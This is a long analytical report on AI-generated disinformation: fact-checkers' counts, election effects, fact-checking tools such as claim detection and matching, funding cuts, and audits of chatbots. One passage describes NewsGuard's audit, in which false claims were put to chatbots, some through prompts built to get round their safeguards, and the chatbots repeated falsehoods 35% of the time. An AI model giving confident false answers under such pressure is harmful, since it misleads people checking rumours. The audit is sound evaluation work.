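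Selective reporting can greatly distort the public record. Suppose 100 newsrooms try the same tool, and it works in 30 and fails in 70. If 20 of the successes but only five of the failures are presented at a conference or described in an article, anyone who looks up the tool will find 25 cases, 80% of them successes. Collections of mistakes such as Press Gazette's have the opposite bias, and they can't be used to calculate an error rate either, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted articles had no mistakes.

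Gorchinskaya's database could help correct this, since it already lists newsrooms and tools. Someone would need to ask each newsroom a year later whether it still uses the tool and, if not, why it stopped.

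## Fact-checkers' counts of AI-generated falsehoods

Tai Nalon, who founded the Brazilian fact-checker Aos Fatos, told the March 2026 conference that 16% of the 619 claims her team checked in 2025, or about 99, involved AI-generated content. The share in 2024 was 7%, and fabricated visuals accounted for much of the growth. Nalon said such content had drawn more than 32 million views on TikTok in Brazil, and 2.1 million interactions on Facebook and Instagram.

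The Reuters Institute's summary doesn't explain how Aos Fatos counted. "Involved AI-generated content" could cover an entirely synthetic video, a real photograph with one altered detail or a genuine clip with a cloned voice. Without the number of claims checked in 2024, readers also can't tell whether AI cases grew as fast as their share did. The 32 million views are hard to judge without view counts for other falsehoods.

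### Counts from Brazil, India and Europe

Lupa, another Brazilian fact-checker, did about as many checks as Aos Fatos in 2025 but found AI in far more of them. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) counts 159 AI cases at Lupa, or 25% of its checks, up from 39 (4.6%) in 2024. The gap between Aos Fatos's 16% and Lupa's 25% is too large to be chance, so the two organisations must have chosen different claims or used different definitions of AI content.

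Lupa's percentages also make the growth look faster than it was, because its total number of checks, calculated from those percentages, appears to have fallen from about 848 to about 636. AI cases roughly quadrupled, while their share of checks grew more than fivefold. If Lupa had done as many checks as in 2024, the same 159 cases would have made up 19% of the total.

In 2024, Lupa mostly found AI in scams, such as deepfakes of celebrities promoting fraudulent websites. By 2025, almost 45% of the AI content had an ideological slant, up from 33%. More than three-quarters of it used the face or voice of a well-known person, usually a political leader.

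In India, the fact-checking site BOOM reported that AI's share of its checks doubled to 20% in 2025.

The longest-running figures come from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body that sends a monthly questionnaire to its network of fact-checking organisations. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) reports a record AI-generated share, which NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) gives as 12%. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) reports another record in December. The share reached 20% in January and again in March, the month covered by EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). It then fell to about 11% in May and rose to 15% in June, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026).

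| Who counted | Period | Checks involving AI | All checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aos Fatos, Brazil | 2025 | About 99 | 619 | 16% |
| Lupa, Brazil | 2024 | 39 | About 848 | 4.6% |
| Lupa, Brazil | 2025 | 159 | About 636 | 25% |
| EDMO, 32 organisations | October 2025 | 210 | 1,722 | 12% |
| EDMO, 38 organisations | December 2025 | 252 | 1,605 | 16% |
| EDMO, 34 organisations | January 2026 | About 327 | 1,633 | 20% |
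| EDMO, 34 organisations | March 2026 | 338 | 1,690 | 20% |
| EDMO, 32 organisations | June 2026 | 210 | 1,361 | 15% |

EDMO's network published 210 articles about AI content in both October 2025 and June 2026. These made up a larger share of the total in June only because the organisations published fewer articles overall, and the organisations weren't all the same in the two months. EDMO counts articles, so a fake video that ten members debunk adds ten to the total. Such duplication was probably common in March, when 39% of all the articles were about the Iran war.

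The monthly figures vary with the news. *Flooding reality*, an essay by Cesarini, the chair of EDMO's executive board, describes disinformation as shifting towards the events that attract the most public attention. In March, that was the war. In June, AI videos of women in World Cup stadiums, often sexualised, became popular, and EDMO thinks this trend probably caused the increase. Short-lived trends like this can raise the monthly share by several percentage points.

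Lupa has also attempted a worldwide count using Fact Check Explorer, Google's search tool for published fact-checks. Ferreira (2026), in *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*, reports that Lupa found 160 checks of AI falsehoods in 2023 and 578 in 2025, with another 205 by March 2026. There is no total number of fact-checks from which to calculate AI's share. The count must also be far from complete, because EDMO's members published 338 such checks in March 2026 alone.

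### Why a share of fact-checks isn't a share of falsehoods

Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading, could do harm and can be settled with evidence, and they respond to what their audiences ask about. The claims they check are therefore not a random sample. Clara Jiménez Cruz of Maldita said that her team often has to deal with viral content that is obviously AI-generated. Each check of such content raises the share of fact-checks that involve AI, even if hardly anyone believed it.

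Contracts with platforms also influence the choice. *The Great Retreat* (2026), a white paper from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which Jiménez Cruz chairs, describes the programmes that Meta and TikTok run with fact-checkers in Europe. An organisation with such a contract has a reason to check posts on those platforms, where images and videos are very common, before it checks a radio interview or a speech in parliament.

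AI images and videos can also be easier to identify than AI text. A picture may contain a garbled shop sign or a hand with six fingers, but a false article written by a chatbot looks much like one written by a person. A fact-checker may debunk the article without learning that AI wrote it.

AI's share of fact-checks can rise without any change in the falsehoods circulating, because it also depends on which ones fact-checkers examine. In a hypothetical country, 10,000 falsehoods circulate in a year, 1,000 of them (10%) made with AI. A fact-checker examines one in 20 of the ordinary falsehoods (450) and one in ten of the AI ones (100), so AI's share of the fact-checks is 18%. The next year the same number of each circulates, but readers have become worried about deepfakes and the fact-checker examines one in five of the AI falsehoods. AI's share rises to 31% (200 out of 650). Fact-checks can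 also understate AI's share of falsehoods if much of the AI content is text that nobody recognises as AI-generated.

Fact-checkers' own publications often blur the distinction between the disinformation they check and the disinformation in circulation. EDMO presented the 16% for December as the share of disinformation made or manipulated with AI, but it was the share of fact-checking articles about such content. EFCSN cited the same figure as evidence that the volume of AI disinformation had reached unprecedented levels. The volume may well have been unprecedented, but a percentage of fact-checks can't establish that.

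Year-to-year changes in AI's share of checked falsehoods are more trustworthy than the share in any one year, because a constant bias affects both years. The share rose between 2024 and 2025 at Aos Fatos, Lupa and BOOM, which work in two very different countries, so AI falsehoods almost certainly became more common. The size of the increase is unclear because fact-checkers were also paying more attention to AI.

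### A sample of posts that people saw

A better method is to draw a random sample of posts and have fact-checkers examine every post in the sample. The *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), by the non-profit Science Feedback and its partners, comes close to this. They collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. For most platforms, they searched for about 100 keywords per language about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics.

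The researchers then drew 500 posts per platform and country. A post with a million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000, so the sample reflects what people saw rather than everything that was uploaded. Professional fact-checkers judged whether each post was false or misleading and, if so, whether it contained AI-generated images or video. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

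| Platform | Misinformation, share of sampled posts | AI images or video, share of misinformation | AI misinformation, share of sampled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| YouTube | 12% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| X | 11% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 8% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | None found | None found |

The AI-generated share of falsehoods varies much more between platforms than between fact-checkers' counts. An organisation that mostly monitors TikTok will report a far higher share than one that monitors X, even if neither makes any mistakes.

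Health made up about 43% of the misinformation in the sample, and well over half of the AI misinformation on TikTok and YouTube. One YouTube channel consisted entirely of videos of an invented doctor in a white coat, who claimed among other things that honey raises testosterone. In EDMO's June count, only about 9% of fact-checks concerned health, including COVID-19. Some of that gap exists because the researchers searched for keywords on five topics, one of which was health. But the gap also suggests that fact-checkers give politics and war more weight than those subjects have in people's feeds.

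The last column of the table overstates AI misinformation as a share of everything people see, because the researchers chose topics where falsehoods are common. Half of the keywords were either typical of misleading posts or ambiguous. The AI shares are probably too low, because they leave out AI-written text and the fact-checkers will have missed some of the better fakes.

Only 16.5% of the AI misinformation carried a visible label. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, with no labels elsewhere. These are probably each platform's contribution to the overall figure, since they add up to almost exactly 16.5%. They can't be the labelling rates on each platform, because the overall rate would then be below 14%.

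The study's results also fit with AI adding to the total amount of misinformation rather than just replacing older kinds, such as photographs from a different war. Between spring and October 2025, misinformation rose from about 20% to 25% of sampled posts on TikTok and from 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, the two platforms where AI misinformation is most common. It was broadly stable on Facebook, X and Instagram. But the researchers didn't measure AI content in the spring. Some of the rise may also be due to a change in how they collected posts, because TikTok and YouTube gave them official access to data for the October round.

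### The dispute over elections

All three fact-checkers at the conference described generative AI as a turning point comparable to the early days of the internet. By contrast, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a well-known 2025 paper by Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute and Sacha Altay, concluded that AI had mattered far less in the 2023 and 2024 elections than familiar influences, including politicians' willingness to lie.

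Simon and Altay's *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version written for the Institute, accepts that AI can produce convincing falsehoods cheaply and assumes for the sake of argument that people use it only for that. It argues that a falsehood still has to reach people who already have more to read and watch than they have time for. Those who consume a lot of misinformation tend to look for it because it suits their views, and they could already find plenty online. More supply changes little unless some of that demand was unmet.

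Making AI-generated falsehoods more realistic may not make them much more persuasive. An old photograph with a false caption costs nothing and is often enough for someone who wants to believe it. People also judge a video by who shares it. Simon and Altay point out that a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an ordinary account.

Even a message that reaches voters rarely changes their minds. Simon and Altay cite Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments in the United States, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom people voted for in general elections. In another experiment, an eight-month social media advertising campaign aimed at about two million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout.

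This is strong evidence against the idea that AI propaganda will convert large numbers of voters, but weaker evidence about deception. People know that an advertisement is trying to persuade them, whereas a fake recording of a candidate or a false notice that a polling station has moved gives them false information to act on. CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London, lists attempts to reduce turnout among the misuses of AI in elections during 2025, along with financial scams and more sophisticated fakes. Such deception might matter in a very close race without changing anyone's opinions.

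Newer experiments have found that AI can be quite persuasive in conversation. In Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon replies that one of the main studies paid its participants to talk to the AI, whereas voters at home can stop at any time.

The fact-checkers' best recent example is Hungary's election on 12 April 2026. EDMO documented deepfake videos of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, an AI video about the war that would supposedly follow his party's victory, and an AI picture of a huge crowd supporting the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. Most of the false stories its members found favoured Orbán's party, which had been in power since 2010.

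Magyar won anyway, and was prime minister by June. His victory is hard to reconcile with the strongest predictions about AI's effect on elections, since conditions in Hungary were about as favourable to the fakes as they could be in an EU country. The fakes may still have had an effect, because nobody knows what the result would have been without them. AI-generated content often supported stories that politicians were already telling. For example, after the authorities seized a shipment of Ukrainian cash and gold, the government spread false claims of money laundering that implicated the opposition, while AI images on social media exaggerated the size of the haul.

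EDMO's account of the campaign for Denmark's 24 March general election doesn't mention AI in any of its examples. They include falsehoods that could have been produced without generative AI, such as false stories on a pro-Russian Telegram channel and a politician's claim that Muslim immigration had risen by 124% under the prime minister.

Fact-checkers could fairly object that the election result is the wrong measure of harm from disinformation, because some harms would not appear in a vote count. EDMO's *A dystopian electoral campaign will be over soon in Hungary* (2026) argues that the damage from disinformation will outlast the campaign. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *How AI is reshaping election information ahead of the 2026 US midterms*, Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described election officials facing threats of violence because of misinformation,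 some of it linked to AI.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Jiménez Cruz told the conference that misinformation spreads through emotionally moving stories rather than isolated facts, and Cesarini remarked that disinformation follows public attention. Both claims are close to Simon and Altay's point about demand.

They differ more on how many people see false content. Simon and Altay quote a review that found low exposure to it, concentrated in a small group with strong reasons to seek it out. Science Feedback's 25% for TikTok is compatible with that finding, because it is a share of views on a few contentious topics. It doesn't measure how much of a typical person's viewing concerns those topics, or whether a small group accounts for most of the views. Settling the matter would take records of what individual users saw, which the platforms haven't provided. TikTok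 is probably the hardest case for Simon and Altay, because its algorithm chooses most of what people watch and can show them a fake they weren't looking for.

Their review of past elections is also becoming dated. ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, similarly found that older methods, such as misleadingly cut videos and material taken out of context, dominated in Brazil's 2024 elections. But it expected 2026 to be different because the models had improved so much in two years. The rise in fact-checkers' counts since 2024 supports that expectation about the supply of fakes, but it has little bearing on whether the extra fakes change votes.

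### The fear that people will believe nothing

Chris Morris of Full Fact warned the conference that we risk reaching a point where "no one believes anything they'd read or see or hear anywhere". Researchers call one version of this the liar's dividend. A politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a deepfake, and that excuse becomes more plausible as deepfakes become more common.

People can reject real footage on a large scale, as they did in March 2026. During the war with Iran, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. When Israel released videos of him, social media users claimed that AI had made them. According to EDMO, this was one of the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU that month. Fact-checkers' statistics could easily miss such cases, because the video is real and only the accusation is false. A separate monthly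 count of real footage wrongly called AI-generated would show whether the problem is growing.

Some of the best evidence for Morris's fear comes from the sceptics Simon and Altay. They cite a meta-analysis, which Altay co-wrote, of experiments with more than 194,000 people in 40 countries. On average, participants recognised false news well but were too suspicious of true news. If people already tend to doubt too much, large numbers of fakes and warnings about them seem more likely to increase that doubt than to make people gullible. The analysis doesn't show whether suspicion has grown since generative AI arrived. Measuring that would require giving people the same test every year.

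Simon and Altay are more optimistic. They think the spread of AI content may make people value authentic content more, and that people will rely on sources with a reputation to protect. That seems plausible for someone who already trusts a broadcaster or a newspaper. Relying on the source didn't help with the Netanyahu videos, because the Israeli government had released them and the people who doubted them had no reason to trust it.

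## How fact-checkers' AI tools work and how well they perform

On a typical weekday, Full Fact's software processes about a third of a million sentences from newspapers, broadcasts, social media and parliamentary records. Aos Fatos, by contrast, checked fewer than two claims a day in 2025. Fact-checkers can investigate only a tiny fraction of what people say in public, so they have built AI tools mainly to help them choose which claims to check. Most of these tools flag claims for a person, who decides whether they are true.

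### From a podcast to a fact-checker's screen

More than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use Full Fact's tools, which the charity licenses for a fee. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) gives the fullest account of the steps involved. Suppose a guest on a two-hour podcast says, "The flu jab doubles your risk of a heart attack, so cancel your appointment." (Both the guest and the claim are made up.)

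Speech recognition software turns the recording into text, which the system divides into sentences. Claim detection then picks out the sentences that make a checkable factual claim. Full Fact trained a version of BERT, a Google language model, on sentences that people had labelled by type, such as claims about quantities, claims about causes, and predictions. The model should label the flu sentence as a claim about cause and effect, but discard "the economy will grow next year", because nobody can verify a prediction. According to Full Fact, this filter reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands.

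Other models identify the speaker and the topic, and the system scores each claim for "checkworthiness", or how likely it is to be worth a fact-checker's time. Each morning, staff see the highest-scoring claims under headings such as health or education. For long health videos, Full Fact has a prototype that uses Google's Gemini to find the passages most likely to need checking, and staff then watch only those.

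*Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024), a study of how to design rankings of claims to check, describes checkworthiness as subjective and even personal, because fact-checkers weigh several things at once. For example, a team that covers health would want a claim about flu near the top of its list, while a team that covers parliament might not want it at all.

The system also looks for repeats of old claims, a step known as claim matching. For example, Full Fact may have already checked the claim that "influenza vaccination raises the chance of a cardiac arrest by 100%". This means nearly the same thing as the podcast sentence but shares few words with it, so a keyword search could miss the match. A language model instead converts each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like an arrow. Sentences with similar meanings should have arrows that point in nearly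 the same direction.

Full Fact found that comparing vectors often confused claims about different people or places. "Unemployment has risen in Wales" closely resembles "Unemployment has risen in Scotland", but a fact-check of one doesn't show whether the other is true. The team therefore added software that recognises names and parts of speech, and trained another model to estimate the likelihood of a match. More recently it has added generative AI, which needs far fewer examples to learn from. Even so, David Corney, a data scientist at Full Fact, said in News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI* that judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is "quite hard even for humans to do". For example, a heart attack and a cardiac arrest are different medical events, so two claims that seem to match may not.

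A good match saves a lot of work because the research already exists. When several MPs repeated the same misleading claim about migrant numbers, Full Fact used the alerts to ask them for corrections. If the flu claim is new, a fact-checker listens to that part of the podcast, looks for the source of the figure, asks the guest for evidence where appropriate and writes an article, which colleagues review.

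Full Fact and Maldita.es' *Prebunking at Scale* (2025) describes a shared tool that the two organisations have also built for European fact-checkers. It monitors short videos on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Full Fact's software extracts claims from the speech and on-screen text, and Maldita's groups them into narratives, the broader storylines that many separate claims support. The flu claim might be grouped under "doctors are hiding the dangers of vaccines". When a harmful narrative starts spreading quickly in a region, fact-checkers there get an alert. They can then publish a "prebunk", which warns people about a false story or a misleading technique before they come across it.

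### How the harm model scores a claim

The newer tools also rank claims by the harm they might do. They use a model by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, who examined 250 inaccurate or misleading claims to find out why some had led to harm while similar ones had not. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) defines harm as an injury that others can verify, such as illness, violence, a distorted policy or damage to a business, rather than just a false belief or a moment of anger. There must also be research showing that claims of the same kind have caused such harm before.

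The model takes a fact-checker through three questions in order:

- **Would the claim leave a person who believed it with a substantially false understanding?** A report that gets the type of plane wrong in an air crash probably wouldn't. A report that a healthy person has died would.
- **Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm?** Many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story about child abusers in a Washington pizza restaurant, but it took only one of them to attack the place. A damaging boycott needs thousands. Fact-checkers look for signs of belief in comments and behaviour. If they find none, they consider how plausible, simple, familiar and emotive the claim is, and how credible its source seems.
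- **Are the believers able and motivated to act on it, either now or after hearing it repeated?** Anyone with a flu jab appointment can cancel it in a minute. A false story that a rival poisoned a medieval king might be equally popular, but nobody can do much about it.

A few claims do damage whether or not anyone believes them. For example, a false number may become part of an official process, or a made-up headline may trick people into downloading a virus.

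Full Fact's software turns these judgements into a score. Nyariki (2025), in *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, says the software weighs how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act, but doesn't explain how the software combines the three. The method affects the result. For example, using invented scores from 0 to 1, if the flu claim gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the poisoned king gets 1, 0.9 and 0, averaging gives 0.80 for the flu claim and 0.63 for the king, which makes a harmless story look fairly dangerous. Multiplying gives 0.50 and 0, which is closer to Cunliffe-Jones's sequence of questions.

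Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who studied the first trial found that the model could help direct limited resources to the most urgent claims, but this doesn't show that it predicts harm. Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that getting different people to apply the criteria consistently is a challenge, and wants independent researchers to compare the predictions with what happened. That comparison will be difficult because a prediction will look wrong if a fact-check prevents the harm.

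### Why scale produces false alarms

When a tool searches for something rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if it is quite accurate. In a made-up example, suppose a tool processes 1,000,000 sentences, of which 1%, or 10,000, are worth checking. It finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The fact-checkers then get 9,000 correct flags and 19,800 wrong ones, so about 31% of the flags are useful.

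Researchers call the 90% the tool's recall and the 31% its precision. In this example, finding all 10,000 good claims would raise precision only to about 34%, while halving the 2% rate of wrong flags would raise it to about 48%. The developers would therefore save users more time by reducing wrong flags than by finding the missed claims, although a missed claim could be the most harmful of the day.

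True matches with earlier fact-checks are rarer still. In its 2021 slides *Bad information ruins lives*, Full Fact said it needed to compare 100,000 sentences a day with its past checks and found between 0 and 10 matches. If software wrongly matched one sentence in 1,000, it would produce about 100 false alerts a day and at most 10 real ones. At today's volume, the same error rate would produce more than 300 false alerts a day.

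Even perfect detection would give most fact-checkers far more claims than they could check. A team that completes two checks a day can't use 9,000 good flags, so the order of the list matters more than its length. Thousands of bad flags do no harm if the 20 claims at the top are mostly worth checking, but a poor ranking may put a serious claim at number 4,000, where nobody will see it.

### What the published figures show

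Full Fact publishes more about how much its tools are used than about how accurate they are. It says the tools supported fact-checkers during 12 national elections in 2024. It also introduced them to 25 Arabic-speaking organisations, which reported that media monitoring had become faster and simpler. Fact-checkers have published more than 200 articles about claims found there with the tools. These articles are good evidence that the software finds some claims worth checking, but they don't show how many it misses or how many mistaken flags people had to read.

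Full Fact's two main descriptions of its software give no figures for recall or precision, though in one Full Fact says that the added components made claim matching "far more accurate". Full Fact sells licences for the software, so an independent test would be stronger evidence than its own examples.

Such a test takes a lot of work because somebody has to read the sentences the tool discarded. In the invented example, the tool discards 971,200 sentences, including 1,000 that merited checking. A person who read 10,000 of the discarded sentences would find only about ten that merited checking. Measuring precision takes much less work, since fact-checkers read the flagged claims anyway and could record which ones were useful.

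The results would also need separate figures for each language, because a tool could work well in Spanish and badly in Latvian, and an average across 20 languages could hide the difference. Full Fact's own tools worked in three languages in early 2025. The shared European tool started with five, and its developers planned to support more than 20 in 2026. BERT learned from text in over 100 languages, but it doesn't necessarily work equally well in all of them. Smaller languages usually have less text to learn from and fewer past fact-checks to match against. Problems can start even earlier, at transcription, including in Portuguese, which has more than 200 million speakers. Aos Fatos built its own transcription tool, Escriba, because good software for Portuguese was hard to find, according to Nieman Lab.

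Researchers have published more on whether LLMs can judge if a claim is true. Full Fact has a rule never to ask a model this, because it thinks no model can answer reliably. It does ask models who is claiming what in an article, since the text contains the answer. Full Fact explained this rule in February 2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so the reasoning behind it needs regular retesting.

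Early results were poor. Abels (2023), in *Can ChatGPT fact-check*, tested ChatGPT on 40 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had already rated, and ChatGPT matched PolitiFact's rating half the time. A later study, summarised in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, also used PolitiFact claims. It found that verdicts were unreliable even when models were designed to reason at length or could search the web. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the models the most relevant ones with each claim. Accuracy more than tripled on average, rising by 233%.

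The best combination reached a macro F1 score of 0.90 out of 1. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are. The invented claim detector above would score 0.46. "Macro" means the researchers calculated an F1 score for each possible rating and averaged them, so a model couldn't do well by answering "false" every time.

This result is impressive, but it probably measures retrieval of old fact-checks more than investigation of new claims. If PolitiFact's article on a claim was in the database, the model only had to read the verdict and repeat it. A new false claim would not yet have such an article. The low scores without the database also need careful interpretation, because PolitiFact has six ratings, and experienced fact-checkers could disagree about whether a claim is "half true" or "mostly false".

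*Inteligência Artificial e Informação Qualificada*, by Medrado, Araújo and colleagues, compared 1,200 fact-checks by the Brazilian fact-checker Aos Fatos with answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Other LLMs scored how similar each answer was in meaning to the fact-check, and the average score was 0.82. An answer can repeat most of a fact-check's details and still get the crucial one wrong, so this score doesn't mean that 82% of the verdicts were right.

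### Aos Fatos's chatbot and live-coverage tool

Aos Fatos uses retrieval in Fátima, a chatbot that answers questions from the public. *Essa informação é verdadeira ou não, Fátima* (Pessôa Neto and Bomfim, 2024) explains that the original version could send only answers that staff had stored in advance. The newer version searches Aos Fatos's published work for relevant articles, gives them and the question to an OpenAI model, and returns a written answer instead of a list of links. If the archive has nothing on the subject, the chatbot is supposed to decline to answer.

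This design fits the evidence from the PolitiFact study, in which models did much better when given professional fact-checks. It also narrows the range of possible errors, though it can't eliminate them. The search may pick an article about a similar but different claim, as in the Wales and Scotland case, and no fact-checker reviews the answer before the reader sees it. The archive can also be out of date. Horsbrugh describes two precautions in *Aos Fatos using GenAI to surface verified information audiences need*: a note of the period the information covers and a button for reporting errors. The button will catch only the errors that readers notice, and they may miss some because people are less likely to ask questions they can already answer.

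Breaking news is hardest for a chatbot like this, because people ask most about a disaster or an election before anyone has checked the rumours. Pessôa Neto and Bomfim used the 2024 floods in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul for their test.

The Reuters Institute reported that, as of the March 2026 conference, Aos Fatos was also developing Busca Fatos, a tool for newsrooms that would check live coverage and supply context in real time. Full Fact's tools already transcribe live debates and alert staff when a politician repeats a claim that Full Fact has checked. Repeated claims are the easiest to handle live because the research is done. For a new claim, the broadcaster may have a few seconds to choose between airing an unchecked AI answer and saying nothing, and a wrong correction on air could do more damage than a late one.

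### When the public asks a chatbot

Many people now ask a general chatbot instead of consulting a fact-checker. On X, anyone can tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. The reply is public, so a mistake can mislead everyone reading the thread. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* (2025) lists the growing use of AI tools to check claims among the year's main trends, and warns that these tools "can get it very wrong".

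NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests how ten leading chatbots respond to false claims. In August 2025, according to Euronews (2025), it put ten false claims to each chatbot in three ways, as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a prompt designed to get round the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots gave false information 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to Notebookcheck.

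The chatbots may have given more wrong answers, and more right ones, because they answered more often, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean they had become worse at fact-checking. In 2024 they gave no answer 31% of the time, and 51% of their responses neither repeated the falsehood nor avoided the question. In 2025 that 51% could have risen to as much as 65%. Still, for someone checking a rumour, a confident wrong answer is worse than no answer.

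The figures for individual chatbots are unreliable because each chatbot received only 30 prompts (ten claims, each asked in three ways). Gemini's rise from 7% to 17% is therefore an increase from about two bad answers to five. Two of the three kinds of prompt also push the chatbot towards the false claim, so the overall rate measures how well it resists pressure rather than how often it answers ordinary questions wrongly. The companies have replaced most of the models since the tests.

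An audit like this can't measure the error rate of Grok's replies on X either. People there ask about whatever they see, including trivial posts, jokes and new videos that nobody has investigated. The best evidence would be a random sample of those replies, with fact-checkers judging the same posts before seeing Grok's verdicts.

AI is also writing many of the corrections that X displays. X's Community Notes let users add context to a misleading post, and a note becomes visible only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) cites an analysis by the news site Indicator, which found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. The ratings are a form of human review, but the raters are volunteers who can agree on a note without having checked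 it.

### Who pays for fact-checking now

Meta's fact-checking programme, which began in 2016, pays independent organisations to check posts on its platforms. In January 2025 the company announced that it would end the programme in the United States and eventually worldwide. It has since closed the US programme and replaced it with Community Notes. Nyariki reports that several outlets had to scale down and that nearly a third of accredited organisations closed, a figure that apparently covers only the US.

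The programme still runs in other countries, but Meta is preparing to replace it in much of Latin America. On 9 September 2026 it began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, with the stated aim of ending the need for professional fact-checking there. It gave no timetable, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. Brazil isn't on the list. In Reta (2026), in *Checagem profissional de conteúdo nas redes vive crise na América Latina*, a Brazilian researcher suggests that the country's stricter rules for platforms may lead Meta to a different decision there. (The news agency AFP produced both of these reports, and it is one of the fact-checkers Meta pays.)

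Fact-check labels cover far more posts than notes do, mostly because of claim matching. When a fact-checker in Meta's programme rates a post as false, software finds copies and labels those too. Each note covers a single post, so an identical copy needs its own note and its own round of voting. Mündges compares the 49 million pieces of content that carried a fact-check label in the EU in 2025 with the 50,000 or so notes published in the US in about a year and a half, which is roughly 135,000 labels a day against 100 notes. A "false" rating also used to reduce a post's reach, which a note doesn't.

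Meta says it labels twice as many posts a day through notes as it did under the American fact-checking programme. That is hard to reconcile with the European figures unless Meta's comparison leaves out the copies. The notes also seem to cover different claims. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its system is newer and needs time. The sample reflects only one agency's choices of what to check, but the posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud.

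Google's withdrawal of funding affected the tools more directly. In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended its support. The year before, that support had been worth more than £1 million, over a third of the charity's income. Full Fact believes that Google and other technology companies wanted to please the US administration. Google has also stopped funding AAP FactCheck in Australia, according to UTS (2025).

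| Source of Full Fact's income | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, directly or through the Tides foundation | £849,000 | £360,000 |
| Meta | £353,000 | £407,000 |
| EFCSN, for Prebunking at Scale | None | £260,000 |
| Individual donors, including tax relief | £403,000 | £427,000 |
| Total income, all sources | About £2.9 million | £3.05 million |

The 2024 total comes from Press Gazette, and the other figures come from Full Fact's *Funding*, which lists larger contributions. Google's named grants in 2024 add up to less than £1 million, presumably because some of its money arrived through other organisations. Some Google money still arrived that way in 2025. Faktograf's *Prebunking at scale* states that Google.org, the company's charitable arm, funds the Prebunking at Scale project. Counting that project, Google and Meta still supplied about a third of Full Fact's income in 2025, and the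 total rose slightly. The full effect of the cuts should appear in the accounts for 2026.

*Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Full Fact cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, at the end of 2025 and is probably publishing fewer fact-checks than before. Full Fact owns the AI tools and continues to develop them. A new £400,000 grant from the Patrick J McGovern Foundation is for a different project, a benchmark of how accurate and reliable LLMs are. Full Fact's latest fundraising appeal, *Fighting misinformation* (Big Give, 2026), still mentions "significant income gaps".

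The cuts are a particular problem for fact-checking organizations whose tools find more claims than people can check. Software can process twice as many sentences at little extra cost, but somebody still has to phone the podcast guest and read the medical research. An organization that keeps its AI and loses a quarter of its staff will have fewer people to check a longer list of claims.

### Reaching people who don't read fact-checks

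Clara Jiménez Cruz said at the conference that she doubts fact-checkers can tell stories "as emotionally engaging as disinformation", and faster checking doesn't solve that problem. A listener who fears that doctors are hiding something may accept that the flu jab figure is wrong and still believe the next claim of the same kind. Maldita's software can't make a frightened person trust the correction, though it can recognise that storyline across hundreds of videos.

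Jiménez Cruz proposed working more through "trusted proxies", meaning community figures and influencers who already have a connection with the audience. This fits with what Mark Frankel, Full Fact's head of public affairs, told Tobitt. He said that the most engaged people are often the ones who see Full Fact's fact-checks, and that Meta's labels were valuable because they reached others who would never visit its website. If those labels disappear outside the US too, fact-checkers will need another way to reach those people.

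A nurse with a large following among young parents might correct the flu claim more persuasively than any fact-checking organisation. But fact-checkers would have to find many such people, in many communities, and persuade them to risk annoying their followers. They would also have to give up some control over the wording, because an influencer who reads a fact-checker's script may soon lose the familiar voice that made people listen.

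## How the news media cover AI

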